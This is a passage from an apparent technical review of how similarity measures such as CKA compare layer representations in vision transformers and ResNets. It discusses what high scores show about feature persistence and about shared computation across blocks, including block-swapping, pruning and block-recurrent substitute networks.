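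One response is to give the score a zero point. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a calibration that repeatedly shuffles how the images are paired and records the scores that arise by chance. Scores below a chosen upper percentile of these chance scores become 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The calibration works for any similarity measure. Xiong and colleagues object that such a zero point doesn't remove the bias from sampling few images or neurons.

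Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, use only the order of distances between images, not their sizes. Their triplet similarity index is the share of image triplets for which two layers agree on whether the first image is closer to the second than to the third. If ties are rare, unrelated layers score about 0.5 regardless of their width or the number of images.

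Outliers have little effect on such a count. One corrupted image among 10,000 appears in only 3 of every 10,000 triplets, so it can shift the index by at most 0.0003. If 1% of the images are corrupted, the limit is about 0.03. The drawback is that a tiny difference in distance counts as much as a huge one. The index looks well suited to checking a CKA heatmap, because it is insensitive to outliers, which can distort CKA more than anything else.

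### Checks to report

Shuffled images show what CKA score arises without any real correspondence, but an untrained network is needed to show what score arises without any learning. Davari and colleagues compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. The early layers of all three were fairly similar under CKA, although their filters looked nothing alike and their features were not equally useful for linear classification.

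The same control matters when comparing layers within a single ViT. An untrained ViT already has skip connections, so its layers may resemble one another before training. If the CKA scores between its layers were as uniformly high as a trained model's, the architecture and starting weights would explain the uniformity.

A careful study would report the following checks:

| Check | What it can expose |
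|---|---|
| State the estimator, the number of images, and which tokens or positions make up a row | Scores that aren't comparable with other studies |
| Shuffle the images in one of the two layers | Similarity that comes from width or sample size |
| Repeat with an untrained copy of the network | Similarity that comes from the architecture alone |
| Remove the most extreme images, then the longest tokens | Scores that depend on a few images or tokens |
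| Use another estimator, and a measure that isn't based on variance | Patterns peculiar to one formula |
| Repeat with CLS tokens, averaged patches and flattened tokens | Patterns that depend on how one summarises an image |
| Use a second set of images | Patterns peculiar to one dataset |

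## Does a high similarity score show that individual features persist?

If the CKA between blocks 3 and 10 of a ViT is 0.95, and neither outliers nor a biased estimator has distorted it, the two blocks arrange the images in much the same way. But a feature of block 3, such as one for fur, may no longer exist in block 10. Muttenthaler and colleagues make a similar point, that representational similarity methods in general don't show whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

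### Four senses of persistence

Suppose the feature for fur in block 3 is a direction w, so the dot product of w with a token's vector is large when the patch shows fur. Saying that this feature persists in block 10 can then mean four different things.

| Sense | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout | The direction w still gives the value for fur | Apply w, unchanged, to the later activations |
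| Refitted readout | Some direction gives the value for fur | Fit a new linear probe to the later activations |
| Matching unit | One unit of the later layer is active on the same images | Search the neurons, or the units of a dictionary trained on that layer |
| Dependence | Later layers rely on the earlier copy of fur | Remove fur at block 3 and run the rest of the network |

A fixed readout only makes sense between layers that share the same coordinates, which means anywhere along the residual stream in a ViT but only within a stage in a ResNet. If a feature has a fixed readout, it also has a refitted one, because the original direction is one of the options when refitting. But if a block moves a feature such as fur to a different direction, a refitted readout can still work even though the fixed one fails.

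A refitted readout doesn't guarantee a single matching unit either. A probe could recover "furry animal" by adding up units for ears, paws and coat texture. Later layers can also depend on a feature without any of the other kinds of persistence. Block 4 might use fur to help identify a mammal, and block 5 might then erase the information about fur. Later layers would still depend on the earlier copy, even if no readout could find fur in block 10.

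In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) test two of these senses using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. To test for a fixed readout, they train an SAE on one layer, apply it unchanged to another, and check whether each unit ranks the images in the same order. To test for a matching unit, they train a separate SAE on each layer and, for each unit in one, find the unit in the other that ranks the images most similarly.

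A low score on the fixed test may mean that the feature has disappeared, or only that it has rotated, shifted or split. The test with separate SAEs avoids this problem, but it works only if both SAEs have learned the feature. Järve and colleagues therefore keep the higher of the two scores. This makes them less likely to miss a feature, but the combined score doesn't show in which sense the feature persists.

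### Carried or recomputed?

Suppose the value along the fur direction is 2 after block 3 and 2 again after block 10. The skip connections may have carried it there, with no branch in between writing along that direction. Or block 5 may have cleared it by writing −2, and block 9 may have written 2 again based on the animal's ears and paws. The activations after blocks 3 and 10 can be the same in both cases, so no comparison of those two layers alone can distinguish the two cases, whether it uses CKA, probes or SAEs.

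One way to tell the cases apart is to record what every branch in between writes along w. The values are all zero if the skip connections carried the fur feature, and −2 followed by 2 if the network erased and recomputed it. Norm ratios are too coarse to show this difference.

Removing the fur feature after block 3 and running the remaining blocks tests whether later blocks depend on it, which is slightly different from whether it persists. If fur is then missing from block 10, block 10 depended on the earlier copy, but block 5 may have moved that copy to another direction and block 9 may have moved it back. If fur returns, later blocks can compute it from other information. They might do so only when it is missing, so its return doesn't prove that they normally recompute it.

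### CKA as a cosine between two lists of variances

In full, the sum over pairs of principal components that Kornblith and colleagues derived for linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of component i in the first layer, and uᵢ lists that component's values over the images, scaled to length 1. The second layer's μⱼ and vⱼ are defined the same way.

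Suppose that each layer consists of independent features, with directions at right angles to one another. We can then take the features themselves as the principal components. The squared dot product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components are the same feature and 0 if they are different features. Only the matching pairs remain:

CKA = Σₖ aₖ bₖ / (√Σₖ aₖ² × √Σₖ bₖ²)

aₖ is the variance of feature k in the earlier layer and bₖ its variance in the later one, with 0 for a feature that a layer doesn't have. For independent features, CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two layers' lists of variances. If a block replaces one feature with another, neither adds anything to the numerator, because each has a variance of 0 in one of the layers. Both still add to the denominator.

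If all the features have the same variance and both layers have the same number of features, the similarity score equals the share of the earlier layer's features that persist in the later one. If the variances differ, the score can be very different from that share.

Take two layers with 101 features each. They share one feature, which has a variance of 100 in both. The other 100 features have a variance of 1, and the later layer has replaced them all. The numerator is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The squares of each list add up to 100² + 100 × 1² = 10,100. So

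CKA = 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.99

even though only one feature out of 101 has survived. If the later layer instead replaced the large feature and kept all 100 small ones, CKA would be 100 / 10,100, or 0.01.

The score can also be low when nothing is lost. Suppose two features have variances of 100 and 1 in the earlier layer, and 1 and 100 in the later one. Both are still there, along the same directions, but

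CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 200 / 10,001 = 0.02

A later layer could undo the swap by rescaling the two directions, unless noise has drowned the feature that shrank.

A rotation between layers leaves CKA at 1 but can move every feature to a new direction. To turn every vector by 90 degrees in one step, a branch would need an output about 1.4 times as long as the vector on the skip connection, which is a skip-to-branch norm ratio of 0.71. But smaller turns can add up. A branch output one tenth as long as the skip vector can turn it by almost 6 degrees, so 16 such additions are enough for a 90-degree turn, and ViT-Base makes 24 additions in total.

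In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues derive that replacing a single principal component with noise of the same variance lowers CKA by that component's share of the sum of squared variances. The formula predicted the scores well on recordings from five experiments with monkeys, so large components dominate CKA in real data as well as in made-up lists of variances.

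Real features are often correlated, and their directions overlap. A principal component can then mix many features, and the formula with aₖ and bₖ no longer holds for each feature separately. This makes it harder to tell from CKA which features two layers share.

### What would other measures report?

Other measures fail in different cases. In the replacement example, one feature of 101 persists by fixed readout, refitted readout or matching unit. In the swap, both features persist by all three measures. After a quarter turn, fixed readouts no longer work, but every feature still has a refitted readout, and a dictionary trained on the later layer could find a matching unit for it. The examples describe only the activations, so they don't settle the question of dependence.

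| Measure | 100 of 101 features replaced | Two variances swapped | Quarter turn | Closest sense of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | Refitted readout, mostly for large components |
| Cosine between the same token's vectors | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | Fixed readout, mostly for large components |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | Refitted readout |
| SVCCA (keeping 99% of the variance) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | Refitted readout, for the components kept |
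| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 is the maximum) | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0 | Refitted readout with scale preserved |
| Linear regression (earlier layer from later) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | Refitted readout, weighted by variance |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Near 0 | 0.13 | 1 | None directly |
| Linear probes | Find 1 feature | Find both | Find all | Refitted readout, for the properties tested |

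These figures come from the idealised examples. The cosines are for an image on which every feature lies one standard deviation from its average. The CCA and SVCCA figures apply when there are far more images than dimensions. The neighbour overlaps are for normally distributed features, with ten neighbours per image in a set of 10,000 images.

Of these measures, only the cosine between a token's vectors at the two layers changes under the rotation. It compares the vectors position by position, whereas the other measures can stay high when the later layer uses new directions. Even a high cosine can't show that fur has a fixed readout, because one large, unchanged feature can keep the cosine high while all the small ones change.

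SVCCA gives 0 for the swap because of its 99% cut-off. The larger feature accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA discards the smaller one from each layer and compares two unrelated features. The cut-off also affects the replacement example. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components instead, which would raise the score from 0.01 to 0.1.

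Procrustes distance compares two layers after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The version used here first scales both layers' activations to the same total size. Each feature counts in proportion to its variance, rather than its squared variance as in CKA, so large features matter less. This is why replacing 100 small features changes Procrustes distance a lot but barely changes CKA.

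Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each image's closest neighbours that two layers have in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a nonlinear change to all the distances can lower CKA while preserving their order, and therefore each image's nearest neighbours. The paper also shows that the overlap depends on scale. If the number of neighbours is fixed, adding images brings the neighbours closer, so the measure compares finer detail. Two layers could therefore both group pictures of dogs together but differ in which dogs they place closest to each other.

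It helps to report both CKA and CCA because they fail in different ways. A CKA of 0.99 with a CCA score of 0.01 would suggest that the layers share one large component but that many small ones were replaced. A CKA of 0.02 with a CCA score of 1 would suggest rescaling. CCA needs more images than dimensions, so this check won't work on flattened layers, but it can work on the 768 numbers of a ViT-Base CLS token or of an average over its patch tokens.

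### Do the scores follow changes in function?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how well similarity measures track changes in what a linear probe can read or how well a model performs. They argue that a good measure should respond to changes that affect function and ignore those that don't. They tested BERT language transformers and ResNet-14, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, but no vision transformers.

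One experiment deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT base, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, it measured how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and how far the reduced layer was from the original. A distance counted as detectable once it exceeded the distance between models trained from different random seeds.

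| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% originally) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 dimensions, so only about 23 components were left when CKA crossed the threshold. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This result is similar to the replacement example, but it involves real activations and a property that people care about.

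How large a drop in similarity must be to count as a real change depends on how much the measure varies between training runs. Layers within one network come from a single run, so a smaller drop in CKA can still reflect a real change. Detecting a small drop requires the exact numbers, because 0.99 and 1 are almost the same colour on a typical heatmap.

PWCCA did best on this test but badly on another. By PWCCA's measure, two copies of BERT's seventh layer from different random seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA was much better at distinguishing differences in depth from random variation. Ding and colleagues therefore also computed rank correlations over many pairs of representations, where a high correlation means that larger distances go with larger differences in accuracy.

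| What differed between the representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed, BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random seed, BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Sentences unlike the training data | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Layer and random seed, ResNet-14 | Probe for CIFAR-100 classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
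| Random seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

The tests that vary the layer are the most similar to a similarity heatmap, and CKA had the highest correlation in both of those shown here. The deletion experiment therefore doesn't show that CKA is the worst measure in general. In the ResNets, however, the highest correlation across layers was only about 0.5, and none of the measures could predict which ResNet would do better on corrupted images.

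Later tests have also given mixed results. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a study in which researchers deleted neurons from the linear layers of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In that study, CKA and Procrustes distance tracked changes in function better than the CCA measures did.

Cloos and colleagues also started with random noise and adjusted it until it scored as highly similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one of the recorded experiments, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Noise adjusted to a CKA close to 1 still didn't encode which of the two they were attending to as well as the recordings did. The adjusted noise matched the recordings' highest-variance component first, and lower-variance components only at much higher scores.

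No single threshold for a good score worked across measures or datasets. For another recording with a similar task, the score needed for the adjusted data to encode most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Nobody trains a ViT to maximise the CKA between its layers, so its layers may not have this flaw, and the experiment shows only that a score close to 1 doesn't rule it out.

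### What does a high score guarantee?

If features are independent, a high CKA score does set a minimum on how much two layers share. We can measure what a layer shares as the fraction of the sum of its features' squared variances that comes from features the other layer also has. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, CKA can't exceed the square root of the product of the two layers' fractions. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so at a CKA of 0.9, the shared features must account for at least 81% of the sum in each layer.

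A single persistent feature can be enough to keep CKA high. In a ViT-Base token with 768 dimensions, suppose one feature carries 10% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. If a later layer keeps the large feature and replaces all the others, CKA is still about 0.90.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA more directly to readouts. They pick a target, which is one number for each image, and find the best linear readout of it from each of the two layers being compared, with a penalty on large weights. They then take the dot product of the two readouts' outputs over the images. This dot product, averaged over random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA. If they penalise the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, they get CCA.

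CKA therefore measures something close to refitted readout, averaged over targets. In the replacement example, the readouts agree strongly for the one large feature. For each of the 100 lost features, the readout from the later layer is zero, but these cases hardly affect the average. The random targets are also unlike the properties people usually want to read out. A target's values for different images are uncorrelated, so two beagles are as likely to get opposite values as a beagle and a truck.

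Harvey and colleagues show that a small Procrustes distance between layers guarantees that their readouts are close on average. Close readouts guarantee a small distance only when the layers have a low effective dimension. They also caution that decoding accuracy may be an imperfect proxy for function. A high similarity score doesn't show that later layers use a feature, since a later layer can ignore information that a probe reads easily.

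At a CKA of exactly 1, the two layers are the same apart from a rotation and a uniform rescaling, so a refitted readout can recover every feature. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees a correspondingly close match after rotation and rescaling (a Procrustes fit). But CKA may have to be extremely close to 1 to show that a small feature persists. In the replacement example, CKA is still 0.9999 if only one of the 100 small features changes.

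They also show that two representations can have the same features and a low CKA, because duplicating features or scaling them unequally changes the score. When a layer has several copies of a feature, that feature has more variance, much as in the swap. After removing such differences, they find a core geometry for which similarity between layers does imply that individual units match.

That result compares two networks, and it requires a hard task and no redundant units in either network. It doesn't imply that features persist from layer to layer within one ViT. In transformers, it covers the hidden units of the MLPs and the attention heads, but not the individual numbers in the residual stream, so it makes more sense to look for a matching direction there than a matching neuron.

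### What the contrast between ViTs and ResNets does show

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and Procrustes distance were not designed to show that two systems share a mechanism. CKA can't follow individual features, but that would not be a fair reason to dismiss the comparison of ViTs with ResNets.

Raghu and colleagues measured both architectures in the same way. If their scores are sound, the highest-variance directions in a ViT's lower and upper layers arrange the images in much the same way. This is much less true of a ResNet, where either different features dominate the upper layers or the same features have very different relative variances.

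CKA's insensitivity to small components doesn't undermine the finding about ResNets, because a low score means that the large components have changed. Those components can be important. When Kornblith and colleagues compared copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, the large components that the copies shared in the 64-unit last hidden layer spanned about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

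ViTs' higher similarity scores don't show that they keep more features than ResNets do. Two networks could each replace 100 of their 101 features between the first block and the last, yet get very different scores. CKA between those blocks is 0.99 if the surviving feature has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, but 0.01 if all the features have the same variance. ViTs could score higher only because more of their variance lies along a few directions.

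One way to check this is to report each layer's effective dimension alongside the heatmap. Another is to remove the largest components from each layer and recompute the scores, as Nguyen and colleagues did for large ResNets. If the ViT's layers were still much more alike than the ResNet's with the ten largest components removed, the contrast between the two networks would not depend on those components alone.

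## Do layers with similar representations perform the same computation?

Similarity scores compare the representations that blocks produce but don't measure how the blocks compute them. If blocks 4 and 5 of a ViT have nearly the same output, block 5 may be repeating what block 4 did, or it may be doing something quite different but adding very little to its input. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to delete blocks, swap them, or replace several with one.

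### Refining one estimate

The idea that neighbouring blocks share a task is older than the vision transformer. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed it for ResNets and for highway networks, an earlier design with learned gates on the skip connections. The paper argued that a group of successive layers refines its estimates of the same features. For example, the first block of a group might give a rough estimate of a fur feature, and the next few might correct it. This differed from the popular view that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before.

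Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made this more precise. If a block adds a small output F to the stream h, the loss changes by roughly

F · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h) is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each block to move the stream against the gradient, much like one step of gradient descent. In trained ResNets they found a division of labour: the first few layers mostly learned new representations, and the higher ones mostly refined them.

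Refining the same estimate doesn't require the same computation, though. Ten blocks could each correct a different kind of error.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

If a block only refines an estimate, the network should still work without it. Veit and colleagues tested this in 2016 and found, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), that trained ResNets keep working when layers are deleted, but convolutional networks without skip connections don't. The first layer was exceptionally important. The 2023 paper repeated the test on transformer language models and found that deleting any layer but the first barely raised prediction error.

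ViTs behave similarly. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) removed several layers at once, always keeping the first block. Accuracy fell gradually, and larger models lost less of it. The drop was greater for models pretrained on large datasets, perhaps because they use their blocks more fully. Removing attention sublayers reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLPs.

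Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, chose which blocks or sublayers to remove by the cosine similarity between each one's input and output. They deleted 8 of the 40 blocks in the giant DINOv2 model with a relative loss of less than 1% in ImageNet accuracy. In DINOv2, removing whole blocks did less harm than removing single sublayers, possibly because a block's MLP relies on the output of its attention sublayer.

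*LayerShuffle* (2024) trained a ViT-B/16 to cope with its blocks running in random order, and the model also coped with missing blocks. A model trained only to cope with missing blocks did poorly when its blocks ran in random order. A model that works without a block may therefore still fail when that block is swapped with another. If a model still works after a block is deleted, the block wrote little that the classifier needed, but two blocks that can each be deleted may write entirely different things.

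### Phases instead of uniformity

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether similar layers perform the same computation. It starts with heatmaps of the cosine similarity between a token's vectors after different blocks. ViTs of different sizes and with different training objectives all showed phases, which are runs of adjacent blocks whose outputs are much more similar to each other than to the outputs of blocks outside the run.

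This fits with Raghu and colleagues' finding that ViTs are more uniform than ResNets, because a network can have phases and still change less from end to end than another. The measures also differ, since rotations change the cosine but not CKA. However, *Loop to Look Better* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found the phases with linear CKA, in the image encoders of two Qwen vision-language models.

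To locate the boundaries, Jacobs and colleagues choose a number of phases k and search for the cuts that maximise

score = sum over the phases of the mean similarity between all blocks in that phase

They call this a max-cut search. Suppose a network has four blocks, where the first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, as do the last two, and blocks from different pairs have a similarity of 0.5. A cut in the middle gives two phases, each with a mean similarity of 0.95 (counting each block's similarity of 1 to itself), for a total of 1.9. A cut after the first block gives phases with means of 1 and 0.76, for a total of 1.76, so the search selects the middle cut.

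The search always returns k phases, even for a heatmap that fades evenly from the diagonal, so the boundaries need independent evidence. Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-100 and trained a substitute network that reused one block within each phase. The substitute's accuracy was often more than one standard deviation higher with the max-cut boundaries than with random ones. This advantage is modest, since about one in six random sets of boundaries would do as well if the accuracies were normally distributed.

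### Reproducing a ViT with two or three blocks

The block-recurrent hypothesis of Jacobs and colleagues is that a trained ViT's blocks can be replaced with a few shared blocks, each applied several times in a row. For three shared blocks (k = 3), the search divided the 12 blocks of DINOv2 ViT-Base into phases of blocks 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, so the substitute applies its shared blocks seven, three and two times, respectively. It does as much computation as the original but stores only a quarter as many blocks.

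The hypothesis requires the substitute to match the output of every block along the way as well as the last. Otherwise a network could do all the work in one block and still pass. Jacobs and colleagues call their substitute Raptor and train it in two stages:

1. They train each shared block on its own phase. At first, half the loss comes from predicting the next activations from DINOv2's true ones, and half from predicting them from the shared block's own previous output. Over five epochs, they phase out the true activations as input.
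2. They join the shared blocks and train the whole chain on its own outputs, so that each shared block learns to work with the errors of those before it.

They then froze the substitute and fitted simple readouts for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Higher figures are better except for depth estimation, where the figure is an error.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
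|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 shared blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 shared blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 shared blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Base (original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With three shared blocks, Raptor keeps 98% of the original model's classification accuracy but only 91% of its segmentation score, and its depth error is 7% higher. Even with four blocks, it does worse than DINOv2 ViT-Small on segmentation and depth. Both tasks rely on the patch tokens, so Raptor seems to lose local detail that matters little for classifying the main object.

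Raptor's intermediate activations match DINOv2's less closely than the accuracy suggests. Jacobs and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between them is mostly above 0.7, which they describe as consistently high. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so even the best rescaling of one leaves about half of the other's squared length unexplained. The values may often be well above 0.7, but a similarity near 0.7 leaves plenty of room for missing features.

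### How much of the match comes from training Raptor?

Raptor's weights come from extensive training to imitate DINOv2, so its success shows that a few shared blocks can approximate the original. The original's own blocks may still differ. Jacobs and colleagues added parts of their method one at a time to the version with three shared blocks:

| Added in turn | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on DINOv2's true activations only | 3.9% |
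| Training on its own outputs | 72.7% |
| Information about the layer index | 75.2% |
| More weight on the CLS token | 76.7% |
| Joint training of all three shared blocks | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | 83.0% |

The first row shows that a shared block reproduces each step of its phase only approximately. If it reproduced every step exactly, training on true activations would be enough, because no errors would build up. The later training teaches the block to keep its approximation errors under control.

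The layer index weakens the claim of reuse a little. A small network inside each shared block turns the index into scaling factors for the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole block, so the operation can differ between the first and seventh application even though the weights stay the same. This scaling added 2.5 points at that stage of the method, but it may add less or more once the other parts are in place.

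### Can phases arise without shared computation?

In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) object that recurrence is "an overly specific interpretation" of the phases. They argue that independent blocks making small updates to a residual stream can produce the same squares in a heatmap.

Layers can have similar representations without performing the same computation. Suppose a token's vector starts with length 1, and each of 12 blocks adds an update at right angles to everything before it. The seventh update has length 1 and the others have length 0.2. The cosine between any two blocks' outputs is then the length of the earlier output divided by the length of the later one. It is at least 0.92 among blocks 1 to 6 and at least 0.96 among blocks 7 to 12, but only 0.65 to 0.74 across the two groups. A heatmap of these cosines would show two clear phases,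 even though every block adds an update in a different direction.

Tomar and colleagues found that in late blocks of the self-supervised ViTs they studied, the update a block adds to the residual stream can have a larger norm than the stream itself. If such an update were at right angles to the stream, the cosine similarity between the block's input and output would be below 0.71. When the similarity is high despite a large update, the update must therefore point largely in the stream's existing direction. This is some evidence that the block reinforces what the stream already carries, though part of that direction may be the same for every image.

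Tomar and colleagues also replaced each phase with one new block, applied once and trained to match only the original's output at the end of that phase. They report that the resulting networks remain competitive on natural images with half the depth. If one pass can replace a phase, the phase need not be a repeated operation. But the new block, like Raptor, is a trained substitute, so neither can show what the original blocks do.

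Their definition of redundancy also has a problem. They call a group of blocks "functionally redundant" if the blocks' outputs are similar, but each block receives a different input, and comparing two functions requires giving them the same input.

### Swapping the original blocks

In their most direct test, Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three blocks of DINOv2 ViT-Base with copies of other blocks from the same network, without training the copies, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy was preserved when the copies came from the same phase as the blocks they replaced, but collapsed when they came from another phase.

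This is better evidence for shared computation than either the heatmaps or Raptor, because it uses the original blocks and the result depends on the phase boundaries. It also rules out the possibility that any block would work anywhere in the network.

The swaps may also be harmless because the replaced blocks contribute little. If block 5 contributes little, the network may perform equally well with a copy of block 4 in its place or with no block there. Deleting the same blocks would test this, because if blocks in a phase perform the same computation, a copy from the same phase should do clearly better than no block. Distance may also confound the results, since blocks in different phases are usually further apart. Comparing a swap of blocks 7 and 8 in DINOv2 ViT-Base with a swap of blocks 6 and 7 would separate the effect of the phase boundary from that of distance, because both pairs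 are adjacent but only blocks 7 and 8 are in different phases.

Ye and colleagues assume that a phase performs one consistent operation. Their method runs a group of adjacent layers from one phase up to four times, with small trained adjustments that depend on the question about the picture. This improved the average scores of all four vision-language models they tested. But the method repeats the whole group, so the layers within it could still perform different computations.

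### Stochastic depth and untrained networks

Stochastic depth encourages phases. This method skips each block at random during training, so a block must often work with the output of an earlier block than usual. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with skipping probabilities from 0 to 0.9. As the probability rose, the layers became more alike, Raptor reproduced them better, and both networks became more accurate. They excluded the runs at 0.7 and above, where training behaved abnormally.

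Across these networks, similarity between layers correlated strongly with the quality of Raptor's match. Stochastic depth could have caused both, so the correlation doesn't show that similar layers generally share a computation. A stronger test would use networks whose layer similarity differs for other reasons, such as their training objective.

Raptor reproduced untrained ViTs even better than trained ones. Removing the skip connections from an untrained ViT made the match only slightly worse. A good match alone therefore doesn't show that training has produced a reusable computation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases reflect both the architecture and what the network learns. That seems fair, but then only some of Raptor's success can be evidence of learned reuse.

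Raptor reproduced a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 well until the ViT began to overfit, after which the match for the CLS token got worse. An overfitted network may need more specialised steps to memorise individual pictures.

### The CLS token changes late

Within a phase, some types of token change direction more than others. Jacobs and colleagues measured the angle between each token's direction in one block and the next, mainly in the giant DINOv2 model. Register tokens turned least and patch tokens somewhat more, while the CLS token turned sharply late in the network. These angles changed abruptly at the phase boundaries.

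These turns are compatible with Lappe and Giese's finding that the CLS token of a giant DINOv2 model had nearly stopped changing before the last attention layer, as long as the turns happen slightly earlier. A heatmap averaged over all tokens can hide them.

The blocks' updates to the tokens also become simpler in the final phase. Their effective dimensionality falls to about six, and the patch tokens increasingly move together. Late blocks may resemble each other partly because they all change the tokens in this way.

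Small disturbances in a token's direction tend to shrink as later blocks process the token. Jacobs and colleagues found that disturbing a patch token at a deeper layer had less effect on its final direction. But later disturbances to the CLS token had more effect, which fits with the token itself changing in late layers.

### One block for the whole network

If a few shared blocks can imitate a trained ViT, perhaps a single block can learn the task from scratch. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained networks that apply one block repeatedly on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary ViTs of the same width and number of steps. The study used no stochastic depth.

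In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) ran a similar comparison with a stronger training recipe. They also tested a version that shares its attention weights across all steps but stores several MLPs. At each step, it blends the weights of these MLPs into one MLP, in proportions that depend only on depth. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Study and network | Small | Base | Large |
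|---|---|---|---|
| Byra and colleagues: separate blocks | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Byra and colleagues: one shared block | 68.1 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Bulat and colleagues: separate blocks | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Bulat and colleagues: one shared block | 70.6 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Bulat and colleagues: shared attention, 4 stored MLPs | 78.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Bulat and colleagues: shared attention, 8 stored MLPs | 80.2 | 83.2 | 84.0 |

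In the first study, sharing one block lowered the Base-size model's score by only 1.0 point while cutting its parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million. In the second study, it lowered the score by 6.4 points. The second study's better recipe raised the ordinary ViT-Base's score by 3.9 points, but the single-block network scored slightly lower than in the first study. The gap in the first study may therefore have been small partly because the ordinary ViT hadn't reached its potential.

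Width matters in both studies. Byra and colleagues found that greater width fixed the Small network's low accuracy, while more steps or attention heads did not. At the Small width, with 12 steps in total, accuracy rose from 68.1% with one block applied 12 times to 75.4% with three blocks applied four times each, and 78.1% with six applied twice each. Using 12 separate blocks raised accuracy by only another 0.1 percentage points, to 78.2%.

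These networks support a limited version of the block-recurrent hypothesis. A wide ViT doesn't need 12 completely different blocks to classify well, but it does better if its MLPs can vary with depth. These results can't show that an ordinary ViT's blocks repeat one another, because training with shared weights may lead to a different solution than training without them.

Bulat and colleagues also trained their network to match DINOv2 ViT-Base, using only the teacher's final output as the target. A single shared block reached 79.4% on ImageNet, and eight stored MLPs raised this to 83.9%, compared with the teacher's 84.5%. Each stored MLP dominated over one continuous range of steps, much like a phase. They note that nothing in the training objective specifies these ranges, but the design favours continuous ranges because a small network blends the MLPs using depth as its only input, and the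 output of such a network tends to change smoothly.

### The same weights can do different things

A single-block ViT applies the same function at every step, so it is useful for testing what similarity between representations shows about computation. Byra and colleagues computed CKA between the CLS representations at different steps of their Base model. Neighbouring steps were generally more alike, and larger changes accumulated with depth, even though every step used the same weights.

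Similarity between two layers' representations therefore doesn't establish whether they perform the same computation. In the example of 12 unrelated updates, different computations produced similar representations. The single-block network applies the same computation at every step, yet its representations differ substantially between early and late steps.

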